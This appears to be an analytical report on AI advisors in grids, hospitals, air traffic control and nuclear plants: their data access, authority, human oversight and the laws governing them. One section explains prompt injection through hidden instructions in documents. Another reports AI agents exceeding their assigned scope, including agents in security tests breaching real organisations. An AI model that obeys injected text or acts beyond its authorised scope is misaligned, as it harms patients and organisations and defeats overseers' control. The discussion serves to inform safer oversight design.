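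The first attempt did no harm in a simulation, but on a real grid customers would have had the high voltage until the second action took effect. It is therefore sensible for a control room to let the advisor change a copy of the grid freely but give it no access to the real controls. The advisor can then test a recommendation before making it, provided that the copy matches the grid's current state and the test finishes before the decision is due.

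*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) recalculates an agent's answers with an evaluator hidden from the agent, and penalises claims without evidence. In one mode, a person must approve selected actions. Researchers could measure the effect of approval by running the same agent with and without it and scoring both runs in the same way.

### False data and hidden instructions

Giving an advisor more data sources raises the chance that at least one is out of date or wrong. If a ward advisor reads 20 feeds, and each is independently stale 1% of the time, at least one will be stale about 18% of the time. But extra independent sources also let the advisor compare readings.

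Impossible readings are easier to catch than outdated ones. Lim and colleagues report that GPT-4o flagged faults such as a negative flow rate, though they do not say how many faults they tried. A breathing rate of 16 that was correct at midnight still looks normal at six in the morning, even if the patient's breathing has since slowed. A nurse at the bedside may notice the slower breathing if the advisor only recommends a dose, but if the advisor can reset the pump, the dose may change before anyone looks. Showing the time of each reading helps the nurse, and software can block any change that relies on an old reading.

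People may also supply false data on purpose. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) cites studies in which attackers gave AI models false grid data or manipulated AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room until the operators lost critical safety functions. It adds that a safety check cannot reliably catch corrupted data if it reads the same data as the agent. The check needs a separate data source, as in the case of the swapped blood samples.

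Language models are also vulnerable because they receive both instructions and data as text. A letter or web page may contain a sentence written to direct the model, and the model may follow it. Developers can train a model to ignore such sentences, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

The damage from a hidden instruction depends on what the advisor can do. If the advisor reads one patient's record and writes a summary, the instruction could distort that summary. If it can also open other patients' records and send messages, the instruction could expose those records, and if it can program a pump, the instruction could change a dose. A hospital therefore has good reason to withhold write access from any advisor that reads outside documents.

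### Agents that went beyond their task

Agents have also exceeded their assigned scope without anyone manipulating them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

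OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

The agents in the disclosed breaches had tools and network connections, and they were taking tests of hacking ability. An advisor that can only read one patient's record and display a summary cannot break into anything, even if it runs on the same model. These findings do not mean that a ward advisor would change doses on its own, and the incidents do not show how often it would misread a kidney result.

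These tests matter more for an advisor that is meant only to recommend a dose but runs under an account that can program the pump. The hospital is then relying on the model to stay within a limit that nothing enforces. The developers' own tests are a strong reason not to rely on that.

An advisor meant to change doses needs write access, but the hospital can limit that access outside the model. It could set the pump to accept only dose reductions from the advisor's account, down to a fixed minimum. The pump would then reject any increase, whether it resulted from a stale reading, a hidden instruction or a model exceeding its task.

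## Records from AI advisors already in service

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began using an AI advisor around Washington on 21 September 2026. The tool is called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA extended it on 10 November to all 22 of the centres that manage high-altitude traffic. Nuclear plants and hospitals also use AI advisors, with quite different permissions.

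### What SMART reads and who approves its suggestions

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. It uses them to forecast congestion from hours to weeks ahead. For example, if it predicts that 50 flights will arrive in one hour in airspace that can handle only 40, it might suggest that some leave ten minutes later and others take a route further south.

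Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the system serves traffic managers, who oversee the flow through the whole airspace. Most of the people who receive its suggestions are not the controllers who talk to pilots and still keep aircraft apart.

Nelson, in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, describes the FAA's stages of review:

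1. Specialists in Washington validate the data.
2. Recommendations pass through the FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
3. Local facilities consider the proposed change, and their leaders approve or reject it.

SMART therefore has no authority in the sense used here, and is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale. It also seems to have no write access where that access would matter most, since the FAA says it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

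Its information access is harder to review, because no traffic manager can look through 200 streams before approving a ten-minute delay. At the 1% fault rate assumed earlier for a ward advisor's feeds, at least one of the 200 would be faulty about 87% of the time. Most such faults would not affect a given flight, but a reviewer has no quick way to tell which ones would. In practice, he can judge whether the new route looks reasonable, which is the limited kind of judgement that Bainbridge thought was left to people who supervise computers.

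Three stages of review may also protect less than they seem to, because all three groups could miss the same error in a SMART forecast.

A bad suggestion usually does little harm, though. A needless detour wastes time and fuel, and the controllers who keep aircraft apart have radar, which does not depend on SMART's forecasts. Relying on SMART is therefore far easier to defend than relying on a summary of a patient's kidney results.

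The tool still poses an indirect safety risk. FedScoop reports that it is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. But the FAA's leaflet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and that "SMART helps them do that." If the tool's forecasts help controllers by thinning out traffic, a bad forecast can make their work harder by bunching it. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, according to WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), so some of that extra traffic could reach controllers who are already overworked.

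### The objections to SMART

On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend it. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he said he had learned that controllers had no say in its design and no training on it before it arrived at local airports.

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, was more guarded. It told WBOI's reporters that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. The FAA therefore launched the tool without involving the organisation best placed to say how controllers would use it, though, as Nelson points out, this doesn't establish that nobody tested it.

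Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later Beyer helped lead more than two dozen House Democrats in asking the FAA to pause. In their letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they cite research on automation bias and ask how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations, whether staff can override one after local leaders have accepted it, and whether anyone records acceptances and overrides.

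Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has answered such concerns by saying that humans make the decisions, and Buckendorf told KUNR's interviewer that "the machine never makes a decision." That is a good reply to the worry that software will take control of aircraft, but it doesn't address the letter's concern, which is what people do with a recommendation they are free to reject. Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions they received, though they too were free to reject them.

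In October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* quotes their fear that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is a known fault of language models, but SMART uses predictive rather than generative AI, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. It is more likely to get the time of a thunderstorm wrong than to invent a runway closure. The committee members' question about whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability was better founded.

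The timetable is harder to defend. The October letter describes a 90-day evaluation around Washington, which would have run until 20 December, before any national deployment. At the launch, Duffy had said "we slow roll this", and suggested that travellers might not notice a change by Christmas. The FAA deployed the system nationwide after 50 days. Davis reports that officials said they had completed phased testing, staff training and assessments first. But on 24 November another group of House Democrats wrote that they had not yet received substantive information proving the system had been properly validated. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

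### What 180 rerouted flights can show

The FAA's main evidence of benefit is that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Over seven weeks, it helped reroute between three and four flights a day and saved a total of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. These savings are small for an $875 million system, although the FAA was running it in a limited mode.

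The figures don't include how many changes SMART suggested. If it suggested 185 and staff accepted 180, either the advice was excellent or the reviewers approved it with little scrutiny. If it suggested 2,000, the suggestions varied in quality, and the reviewers rejected most of them and kept the best 180. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions would show the total, and the letter of 9 October includes a question about whether the FAA keeps one.

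The average saving of ten minutes is presumably measured against the time the original route would have taken. Nobody flew that route, so the saving depends on an estimate. A reroute can also slow down other aircraft, and an average over the rerouted flights would not include them. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports that the FAA has also publicised a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. That is about four times the average, so it is weak evidence of what a typical flight saves.

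A record of 180 flights provides little evidence of safety. Even if reviewers had studied every flight and found no problem, the true problem rate could be as high as 1 in 60 by the rule of three.

Comparing delays before and after the launch would not help much either, because two network failures close to the launch dates would make SMART look disastrous. On the day SMART started in Washington, a cut fibre-optic line forced the FAA to pause flights across the Northeast. Three days after the national expansion, a communications failure stopped nearly all departures in the country for about five hours. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the second failure, in November, and the contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of network router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. The maker of one of the routers disputes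 the blame, but the dispute concerns only network equipment.

The FAA could have got better evidence by introducing SMART at the 22 centres a few at a time, in random order, and comparing the centres that had it with those still waiting. Flights cross several centres, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but it would have separated the tool's effect from that of problems across the whole network in a given week. The FAA can still run a similar test by randomly choosing days on which SMART records its suggestions but nobody acts on them.

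### Document search and defect reports at nuclear plants

NIVA, an AI assistant available across the North American nuclear fleet since August 2026, has much narrower access. It searches documents and has no connection to plant systems, so it can't misread a live pressure gauge or open a valve. It can still miss a relevant maintenance record, and an engineer who takes a search with no results as proof that no record exists would be making an omission error.

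Software that sorts defect reports has no controls either, but it has more influence. Staff at a nuclear plant report faults of all sizes, and someone has to decide which are urgent. If software sorts the reports first, people may only glance at those it ranks low. Vendors tend to advertise the hours these tools save or how often they sort reports as a person would. The agreement rate is more useful, but a tool could match people on 99% of reports and still get the most important one wrong.

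In 1977, a valve stuck at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, with no serious consequences. A report like this would worry people who measure agreement far less than it would worry safety engineers. Ranking events by damage would have put it near the bottom, even though it was the clearest warning of the Three Mile Island accident.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, specialists in the safety of critical systems, argue that nuclear paperwork is itself safety work. An engineer who has to write down why a fault is harmless may discover that it isn't. This is a stronger argument against software that drafts an analysis or closes a report than against a search tool, because an engineer who finds the right document in one minute instead of thirty still has to read it, and has more time to do so.

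Idaho National Laboratory plans a demonstration in which AI runs a reactor. That AI would have live readings and authority over the reactor, neither of which NIVA has. A good record for NIVA in document search would be no reason to expect the demonstration to go well.

### Hospital drafts and prescription renewals

In a ten-week pilot, Stanford gave hospital doctors AI drafts of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. The outlet epocrates reported that doctors used the drafts safely and felt less burnt out, and that their main concern was missing details. Doctors can reliably report their own burnout but not missing details, because they can only report the omissions they notice.

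Suppose an advisor drafts 2,000 summaries and leaves something important out of 40 of them, or 2%. If doctors notice 30% of the omissions, which is in line with the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages, they will notice 12. If they report half of those, the hospital's records will contain six problems, or 0.3% of the summaries. Reviewers who compared a random 300 summaries with the full charts would also expect to find about six, but they would estimate the rate at about 2%.

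A pilot in Utah goes beyond drafts by letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. Under the terms announced in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI could renew drugs in that class without a doctor's prior approval. It is the only advisor in this section designed to gain authority as its record grows.

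Renewals are a sensible place to try this because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and a patient who waits too long may run out of it. But 250 renewals is a low threshold. An AI that made a serious mistake in 1 renewal out of 100 would have about an 8% chance of making none in 250. Even a perfect run would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%, or a higher one if the reviewing doctors missed any errors.

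A doctor checking the AI's prescription renewals might miss some mistakes, because the doctor reads the same record as the AI. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the last prescription and nobody has tested them, neither will see a reason to refuse the renewal. Finding such errors requires following up with patients afterward, including those whose renewals looked routine. The follow-up has to continue after the first 250 renewals, when doctors no longer review each one before it reaches the patient.

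## Laws and regulatory drafts on access and authority

Utah's terms for Doctronic require doctors to review a set number of prescription renewals before the AI may act alone. Few laws have a similar requirement. Most specify who is responsible for the outcome, who may operate the controls or what a supervisor must be able to do, but don't address whether the supervisor actually catches mistakes. The texts also differ in force. Binding rules have legal effect now, guidance indicates how a regulator is likely to judge conduct, and drafts may still change.

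### The pilot's final authority

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations is binding, and its present text dates from 1989. It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. International and European rules give the captain the same final authority, even though collision-avoidance commands take precedence over a controller's instructions.

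Final authority determines who is responsible for a flight, but it does not guarantee that the pilot has good information or working controls. The Lion Air captain, for example, had final authority over his aircraft while MCAS kept pushing its nose down.

The rule does not require evidence about advisors either. Other binding rules require American airlines to put at least two pilots in the cockpit and to test them regularly. Passengers can therefore expect two competent pilots, but nobody has to show that they would notice if a particular advisor left out a warning.

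### Europe's AI levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most detailed scheme for grading an AI's authority. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, guidance from March 2024, EASA builds on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues and sorts machine-learning systems into six levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person | Example |
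|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers, sorts or predicts information | Full | Predicts an aircraft's path |
| 1B | Helps the person choose an action | Full | Suggests a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out the person's decision, or decides and acts under full oversight | Full | Continues or abandons an automatic landing |
| 2B | Decides and acts more independently, and divides tasks with the person as they go | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
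| 3A | Decides and acts, and the person steps in after an alert | Limited | Drone in a fleet with one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | None given |

The nurse's morning summary, which did not fit anywhere on the ten-level scale, is clearly Level 1A. It becomes Level 1B when it recommends a dose.

Level 2A is harder to interpret because it includes systems both with and without authority in the sense used here. It covers an AI that sets up an approach after the pilot has decided on it, and also one that decides whether to continue a landing, provided the pilot can overrule it. On the ward, a pump that waits for the nurse's approval and a pump that acts unless the nurse objects could both be Level 2A, although only the second changes the dose while the nurse is away at an emergency. EASA counts the person's authority as full at this level because the person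 can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. A nurse in another room can do neither, so a hospital that used the scheme should assign the second pump a higher level. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

The guidance is also inconsistent about write access at Level 1. In one passage, the person carries out every action, but in another, the AI may carry out some actions without affecting the level.

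Each system has one permanent level, based on the most it can do. The ward advisor that is allowed to lower morphine by itself would therefore count as Level 2 even while it was summarising notes. This is less detailed than Sheridan and Verplank's original table, which graded each decision separately, but it stops a developer from getting approval for a system's modest uses and then enabling the rest.

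### How level and safety impact set the evidence

EASA's grading depends on both the AI level and what could happen if the system failed. Aviation regulators assign software an assurance level from A, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would not affect safety. The AI level determines which objectives a developer has to meet, and the assurance level helps determine how strictly the developer has to meet them.

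The agency will also initially accept models that learn from labelled examples only in parts at assurance level C or below, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. These limits would rule out even a display that only informs the crew if the aircraft's safety depended on it heavily enough. That is sensible, because the Royal Majesty ran aground after its master relied on a wrong position on a chart.

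A failure's severity rating often depends on how designers expect the crew to respond. Suppose an advisor may report the wrong fuel level. If the designers assume that pilots will check the gauge, the failure looks minor and the developer needs less evidence, but if pilots stop checking, the same failure may be catastrophic. Boeing made such an assumption when it expected pilots to respond to MCAS within three seconds. EASA's list of steps in a safety assessment includes validating these assumptions, which may be the scheme's most important demand for evidence about human oversight.

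At Level 2, EASA also expects trials with users. The developer should show that the AI's picture of the situation matches the person's. If the AI replaces one of two crew members, the operator should revise its procedures so that cross-checking works at least as well as it did with two people. Once the system is in service, the organisation that runs it should keep using operational data to assess its safety.

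These demands require much more than a person's presence, but agreement between person and machine is a weak measure of oversight. The officers of the Royal Majesty believed the ship was where their autopilot placed it, and that position was wrong. A better test would give crews a known number of wrong suggestions and count how many they caught.

EASA has since become more explicit about this weakness. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advises regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That question would apply to SMART, whose reviewers cannot look through 200 data streams.

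The same paper proposes a rule for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. This follows the logic of the decision rule, since a thorough direct check can substitute for a reliable machine, but only if people actually carry it out. The residents at NYU Langone who edited AI drafts had the records available, and errors still got through.

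### The European drafts

In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into rules with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. It is still a draft and, according to Unmanned Airspace, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA took comments from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to its consultation list.

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal classifies systems by their authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. The proposal would also bar safety-related systems from learning while in operation, so developers would have to train a new version separately and introduce it through a documented change. This would help anyone who counts cases without problems before dropping a check, because the advisor would not change during the count.

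The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against any framework that could be interpreted as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Taken literally, that would rule out Level 2B and the more independent uses of 2A. It is also stricter than the practice with older automation, since the Airbus A320 already limits manoeuvres without the pilot's approval. The association's stronger argument is that AI may fail by inventing a solution without alerting the crew. The A320's limits, by contrast, are fixed and engineers can test them.

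The European scheme has a large gap in its coverage of advisors built on language models. Issue 02 places them in a category called hybrid AI, which it leaves for later versions. Proposed Issue 03, a draft from June 2026, adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also covers Level 3, where the person may be remote or "not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August 2026.

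At Level 3A, oversight depends on whether a remote supervisor receives the right alert and can respond in time. One supervisor with 20 drones might easily manage a single alert but not five at once, so a trial with one failing drone would be weak evidence of how the supervisor would cope with a storm that affected all of them. At Level 3B, nobody is there to correct the system, so the case for allowing it has to depend on the machine and its automatic safeguards.

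*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. It would attach the general AI requirements to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's outline of the work lists the regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the second proposal was still to come and that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first.

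The delay may matter little for the most ambitious systems, because in October 2024 EASA expected Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. Those forecasts are now two years old. Level 1 advisors could arrive much sooner, and they are the most likely to influence a crew without having formal authority.

The FAA has published no comparable set of levels. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a non-binding plan. It favours introducing AI gradually under existing safety rules, starting with lower-risk uses, and it distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people. An AI system installed in an airliner must still meet the ordinary certification rules. Those rules do not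 cover SMART, because it is not aircraft equipment. The FAA both uses SMART and regulates the airspace.

### Reactor operators and isolated networks

Section 50.54 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, a binding provision older than the Three Mile Island accident, allows only licensed operators to manipulate reactor controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction. Staff may operate other equipment that could affect power only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls, who must be present whenever the reactor is running.

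This rule limits which people may act but does not forbid automatic action. Reactors have long had systems that shut them down automatically. An advisor that adjusted power would instead fall under the NRC's rules on changes to a plant's design, and would usually need approval in advance.

The NRC also requires operators to demonstrate competence by passing a written examination and an operating test, and then regular requalification tests that include simulated faults. When a plant designs a new control room, reviewers using NUREG-0711, the NRC's 2012 human-factors guidance, look for simulator trials in which crews work with the complete system. Of all these regimes, this comes closest to testing whether oversight works, because the trials measure the people and the equipment together. If a plant added an AI advisor, the same method could test whether operators notice its errors. The requirement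 for a true indicator of relief-valve position, introduced after Three Mile Island, also supports oversight by guaranteeing operators a direct check.

Cyber-security rules restrict what an advisor can reach. Section 73.54, binding since 2009, requires plants to protect from attack the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response. The NRC's guidance on meeting it, revised in 2023, describes layers of networks in which data flow only outwards from the most critical systems. A one-way link can enforce this physically. An advisor on the office network could then read copies of live temperatures but could not send a command to a pump, even if it followed a hidden instruction to do so.

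This enforces read-only access outside the model, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. However, a language model hosted by an outside company cannot run inside the innermost layer, and an operator can still carry out bad advice by hand.

These rules may soon change. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency's current AI plan, from 2023, outlines four levels, from a machine that offers insights to one that decides without human intervention, but it sets no requirements for plants. A revised strategy was still months away in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, spoke mainly about the agency's own use of AI, such as helping reviewers find information faster. She said the NRC needed to understand what AI systems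 at the plants it regulates do and how they could fail, and to consider where its approach might have to evolve.

### When medical software escapes device rules

In American medicine, a person's ability to check the advice can take software out of regulation altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act, a binding law of December 2016, exempts decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

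1. It does not analyse medical images, laboratory test signals, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the software is not intended as the main thing the professional relies on.

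The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on how it interprets these conditions in January 2026. The fourth condition decides many cases. If the ward advisor recommends 1 milligram of morphine an hour because the woman's kidneys are failing, the nurse needs to see the kidney result and the guideline behind the recommendation. The FDA also looks for a plain account of what data the software uses, how it reaches its advice and how well it has performed. It also looks for notice of missing or unexpected data, such as a line telling the nurse that the advisor found no kidney result.

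Language models are hard to reconcile with this condition because nobody can follow their calculations step by step. A nurse can still judge the advice against the chart and the guideline if the advisor shows the right passages. But the law requires only that the nurse be able to review the basis for the advice. The physicians using CORA could do this, yet they usually gave up a right answer when a cited passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Software can therefore meet the condition and avoid the FDA's demands for evidence, even though the review that justifies the exemption usually fails when a citation seems to support wrong advice.

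The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device, even if it displays every source, because reviewing those sources independently takes time. A nurse whose patient has almost stopped breathing can't stop to read them first. An alarm or an automatic shut-off may be exactly what such a patient needs. Device rules don't forbid such software, but they let the FDA ask for evidence that it works.

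The 2026 revision also relaxed the limit on single recommendations. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares clinicians from reading lists padded with bad alternatives. But it also means the software determines whether only one option is appropriate, and the pilots in Layton's study judged their own safer route less favorably after the computer suggested another.

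The American and European schemes set the boundary differently on the ward. The table applies to advice that is not urgent and whose basis the nurse can review.

| Ward advisor | Nearest EASA level | Likely FDA treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises yesterday's notes | 1A | Exempt |
| Recommends a dose from yesterday's chart | 1B | Exempt |
| Recommends a dose from live breathing readings | 1B | Device |
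| Resets the pump after approval | 2A | Device |
| Resets the pump unless the nurse objects | 2A or higher | Device |

Between the second and third rows, the advisor's authority stays the same and only its information access changes, from stored notes to a pattern of readings from a monitor. Under the first condition, that change makes the advisor a device. As a side effect, a developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to leave out the live data that would have shown the patient's breathing slowing down.

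The FDA's 2016 human-factors guidance recommends that devices whose misuse could cause serious harm undergo a final test with at least 15 people from each user group. The test provides evidence about how people use a product, but it is better at finding a confusing button than at measuring how often tired nurses miss a rare error. Even if all 15 nurses caught a planted mistake, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%.

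### What privacy law limits

US health privacy rules, binding since 2003, require hospitals to limit their use and disclosure of patient information to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. This resembles least privilege, but treatment is partly exempt, because the standard does not apply when one health-care provider discloses records to another for treatment or requests them for that purpose. A surgical ward can therefore request a patient's full record from her previous hospital without justifying every page.

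The exemption does not mention use inside the hospital. The hospital must decide which staff need which kinds of information for such use, and it may give the treating team the whole record if its policy justifies doing so. An advisor that works for the team can read the whole record on the same basis. The outside company that runs the software isn't a treating provider, so it needs a contract that limits what it does with the data and, where feasible, requires it to return or destroy the data when the contract ends.

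These limits are looser than the earlier calculation about old psychiatric notes would suggest. The rules give special protection only to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main record, so fifteen-year-old psychiatric notes in the ordinary chart do not get it. A hospital could lawfully let its advisor read them for treatment, even if the expected harm outweighed the benefit.

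The minimum-necessary standard also does not ensure that the advisor sees enough information. An advisor that cannot open the laboratory system complies with privacy law but misses the patient's kidney results.

A companion security rule, binding since 2005, requires hospitals to restrict electronic records to people and software programs with access rights, and to record activity in the systems that hold them. The rule does not cover whether anyone checks an AI's work, but the activity logs could help with oversight. A hospital that already logs who opens each blood result could count how often nurses open the original result after reading a summary, at almost no extra cost.

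### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and sets duties for "high-risk" AI across many sectors. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally.
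- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output.
- Interrupt the system safely.

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual in a law, and applies this concern especially to systems that give information or recommendations for a person's decision. It thereby recognises that an advisor without authority may still steer the outcome. Organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

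The EU AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk systems, along with safety components in the supply of electricity. Aircraft systems fall under aviation law instead, which has to take the Act's requirements into account, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to them. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, traces some of the links between the Act and EASA's work. EASA has kept the risk of people losing their skills among its ethical objectives and moved over-reliance on AI into its work on human factors.

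The duties in Article 14 are law but do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. For uses listed in the Act itself, including electricity supply, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

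When they do apply, much will depend on how the word "effectively" is interpreted. A developer might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with an on-screen warning. A similar prompt made no difference to Skitka's students, and training them about the bias helped only partly. Measured results would therefore be better evidence of compliance than users' awareness of the bias.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but no article requires them to declare what share of its errors the people overseeing it catch. If an advisor makes a consequential mistake in 2% of cases, uncaught mistakes could remain in anywhere from zero to 2% of cases, and the declared accuracy does not narrow that range. Regulators could fill this gap without a new law, because Article 9 already requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures fixed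 in advance. A regulator could expect one of those measures to be the number of planted errors that ordinary users catch.

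## Proposals for granting, limiting and withdrawing authority

Even if regulators knew how many errors people catch, they would still need a way to decide which permissions to grant based on that figure. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several methods, along with ways to limit and withdraw authority. None of these proposals is law, and hardly anyone has tested them on people at work.

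### Licensing an AI like a clinician

Hospitals give trainee doctors independence one task at a time. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing AI in a similar way. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises the steps:

1. The AI passes technical tests for each skill it will use, much as doctors pass board examinations.
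2. It works under supervision in an accredited health system, as a resident does.
3. Its licence specifies which tasks it may do, for which patients and how independently.
4. Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow locally, and can withdraw permission.
5. The AI repeats updated tests every year. A board handles complaints and can suspend or revoke the licence.

The ward advisor's licence might cover summaries and dose recommendations for adults. A hospital could still allow only the summaries until it had results from its own patients.

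Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the idea a clever thought experiment but doubt that it settles who is liable for errors. They also question whether licensing boards could acquire the expertise, and expect that some central regulation would still be needed. Bressman and colleagues would keep a role for the FDA before a product reaches the market. They would hold the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for high-risk tasks, and the developer liable as the AI gains independence in low-risk ones. This answers the legal question, but in practice the nurse would be liable for the most dangerous advice even if he had no time to check it.

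Supporters of licensing also disagree about the entrance test. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed their own scheme in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to match the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients under review before receiving a licence for one or two years. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that passing such an exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark". The cockpit tests support this view, since two models with similar exam scores differed more than twofold at the controls. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the supervised period.

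The hospital has to judge the advisor on its original proposals from that period, because the results after review can make it look more reliable than it is. If the advisor makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes, 0.4% of cases still contain one. If the hospital took 0.4% as the advisor's own error rate and removed the reviewers, serious mistakes would rise fivefold.

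*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends silent running, in which a new tool runs alongside normal care without influencing it, before surgeons use the results. It also recommends deciding in advance what would lead a hospital to retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes stages that could follow, from alerts to reviewed recommendations and then to limited action in clearly defined cases. But silent running can't show whether staff would catch the tool's mistakes, because they don't see its advice.

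Hospitals could also certify clinicians. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, suggests certifying them to use a specific AI tool after training on its known failures. This addresses how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, which licensing the AI does not address. But a certificate based on attendance alone would be weak evidence that a clinician can catch them, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions minutes after their training.

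### What a software update does to a record

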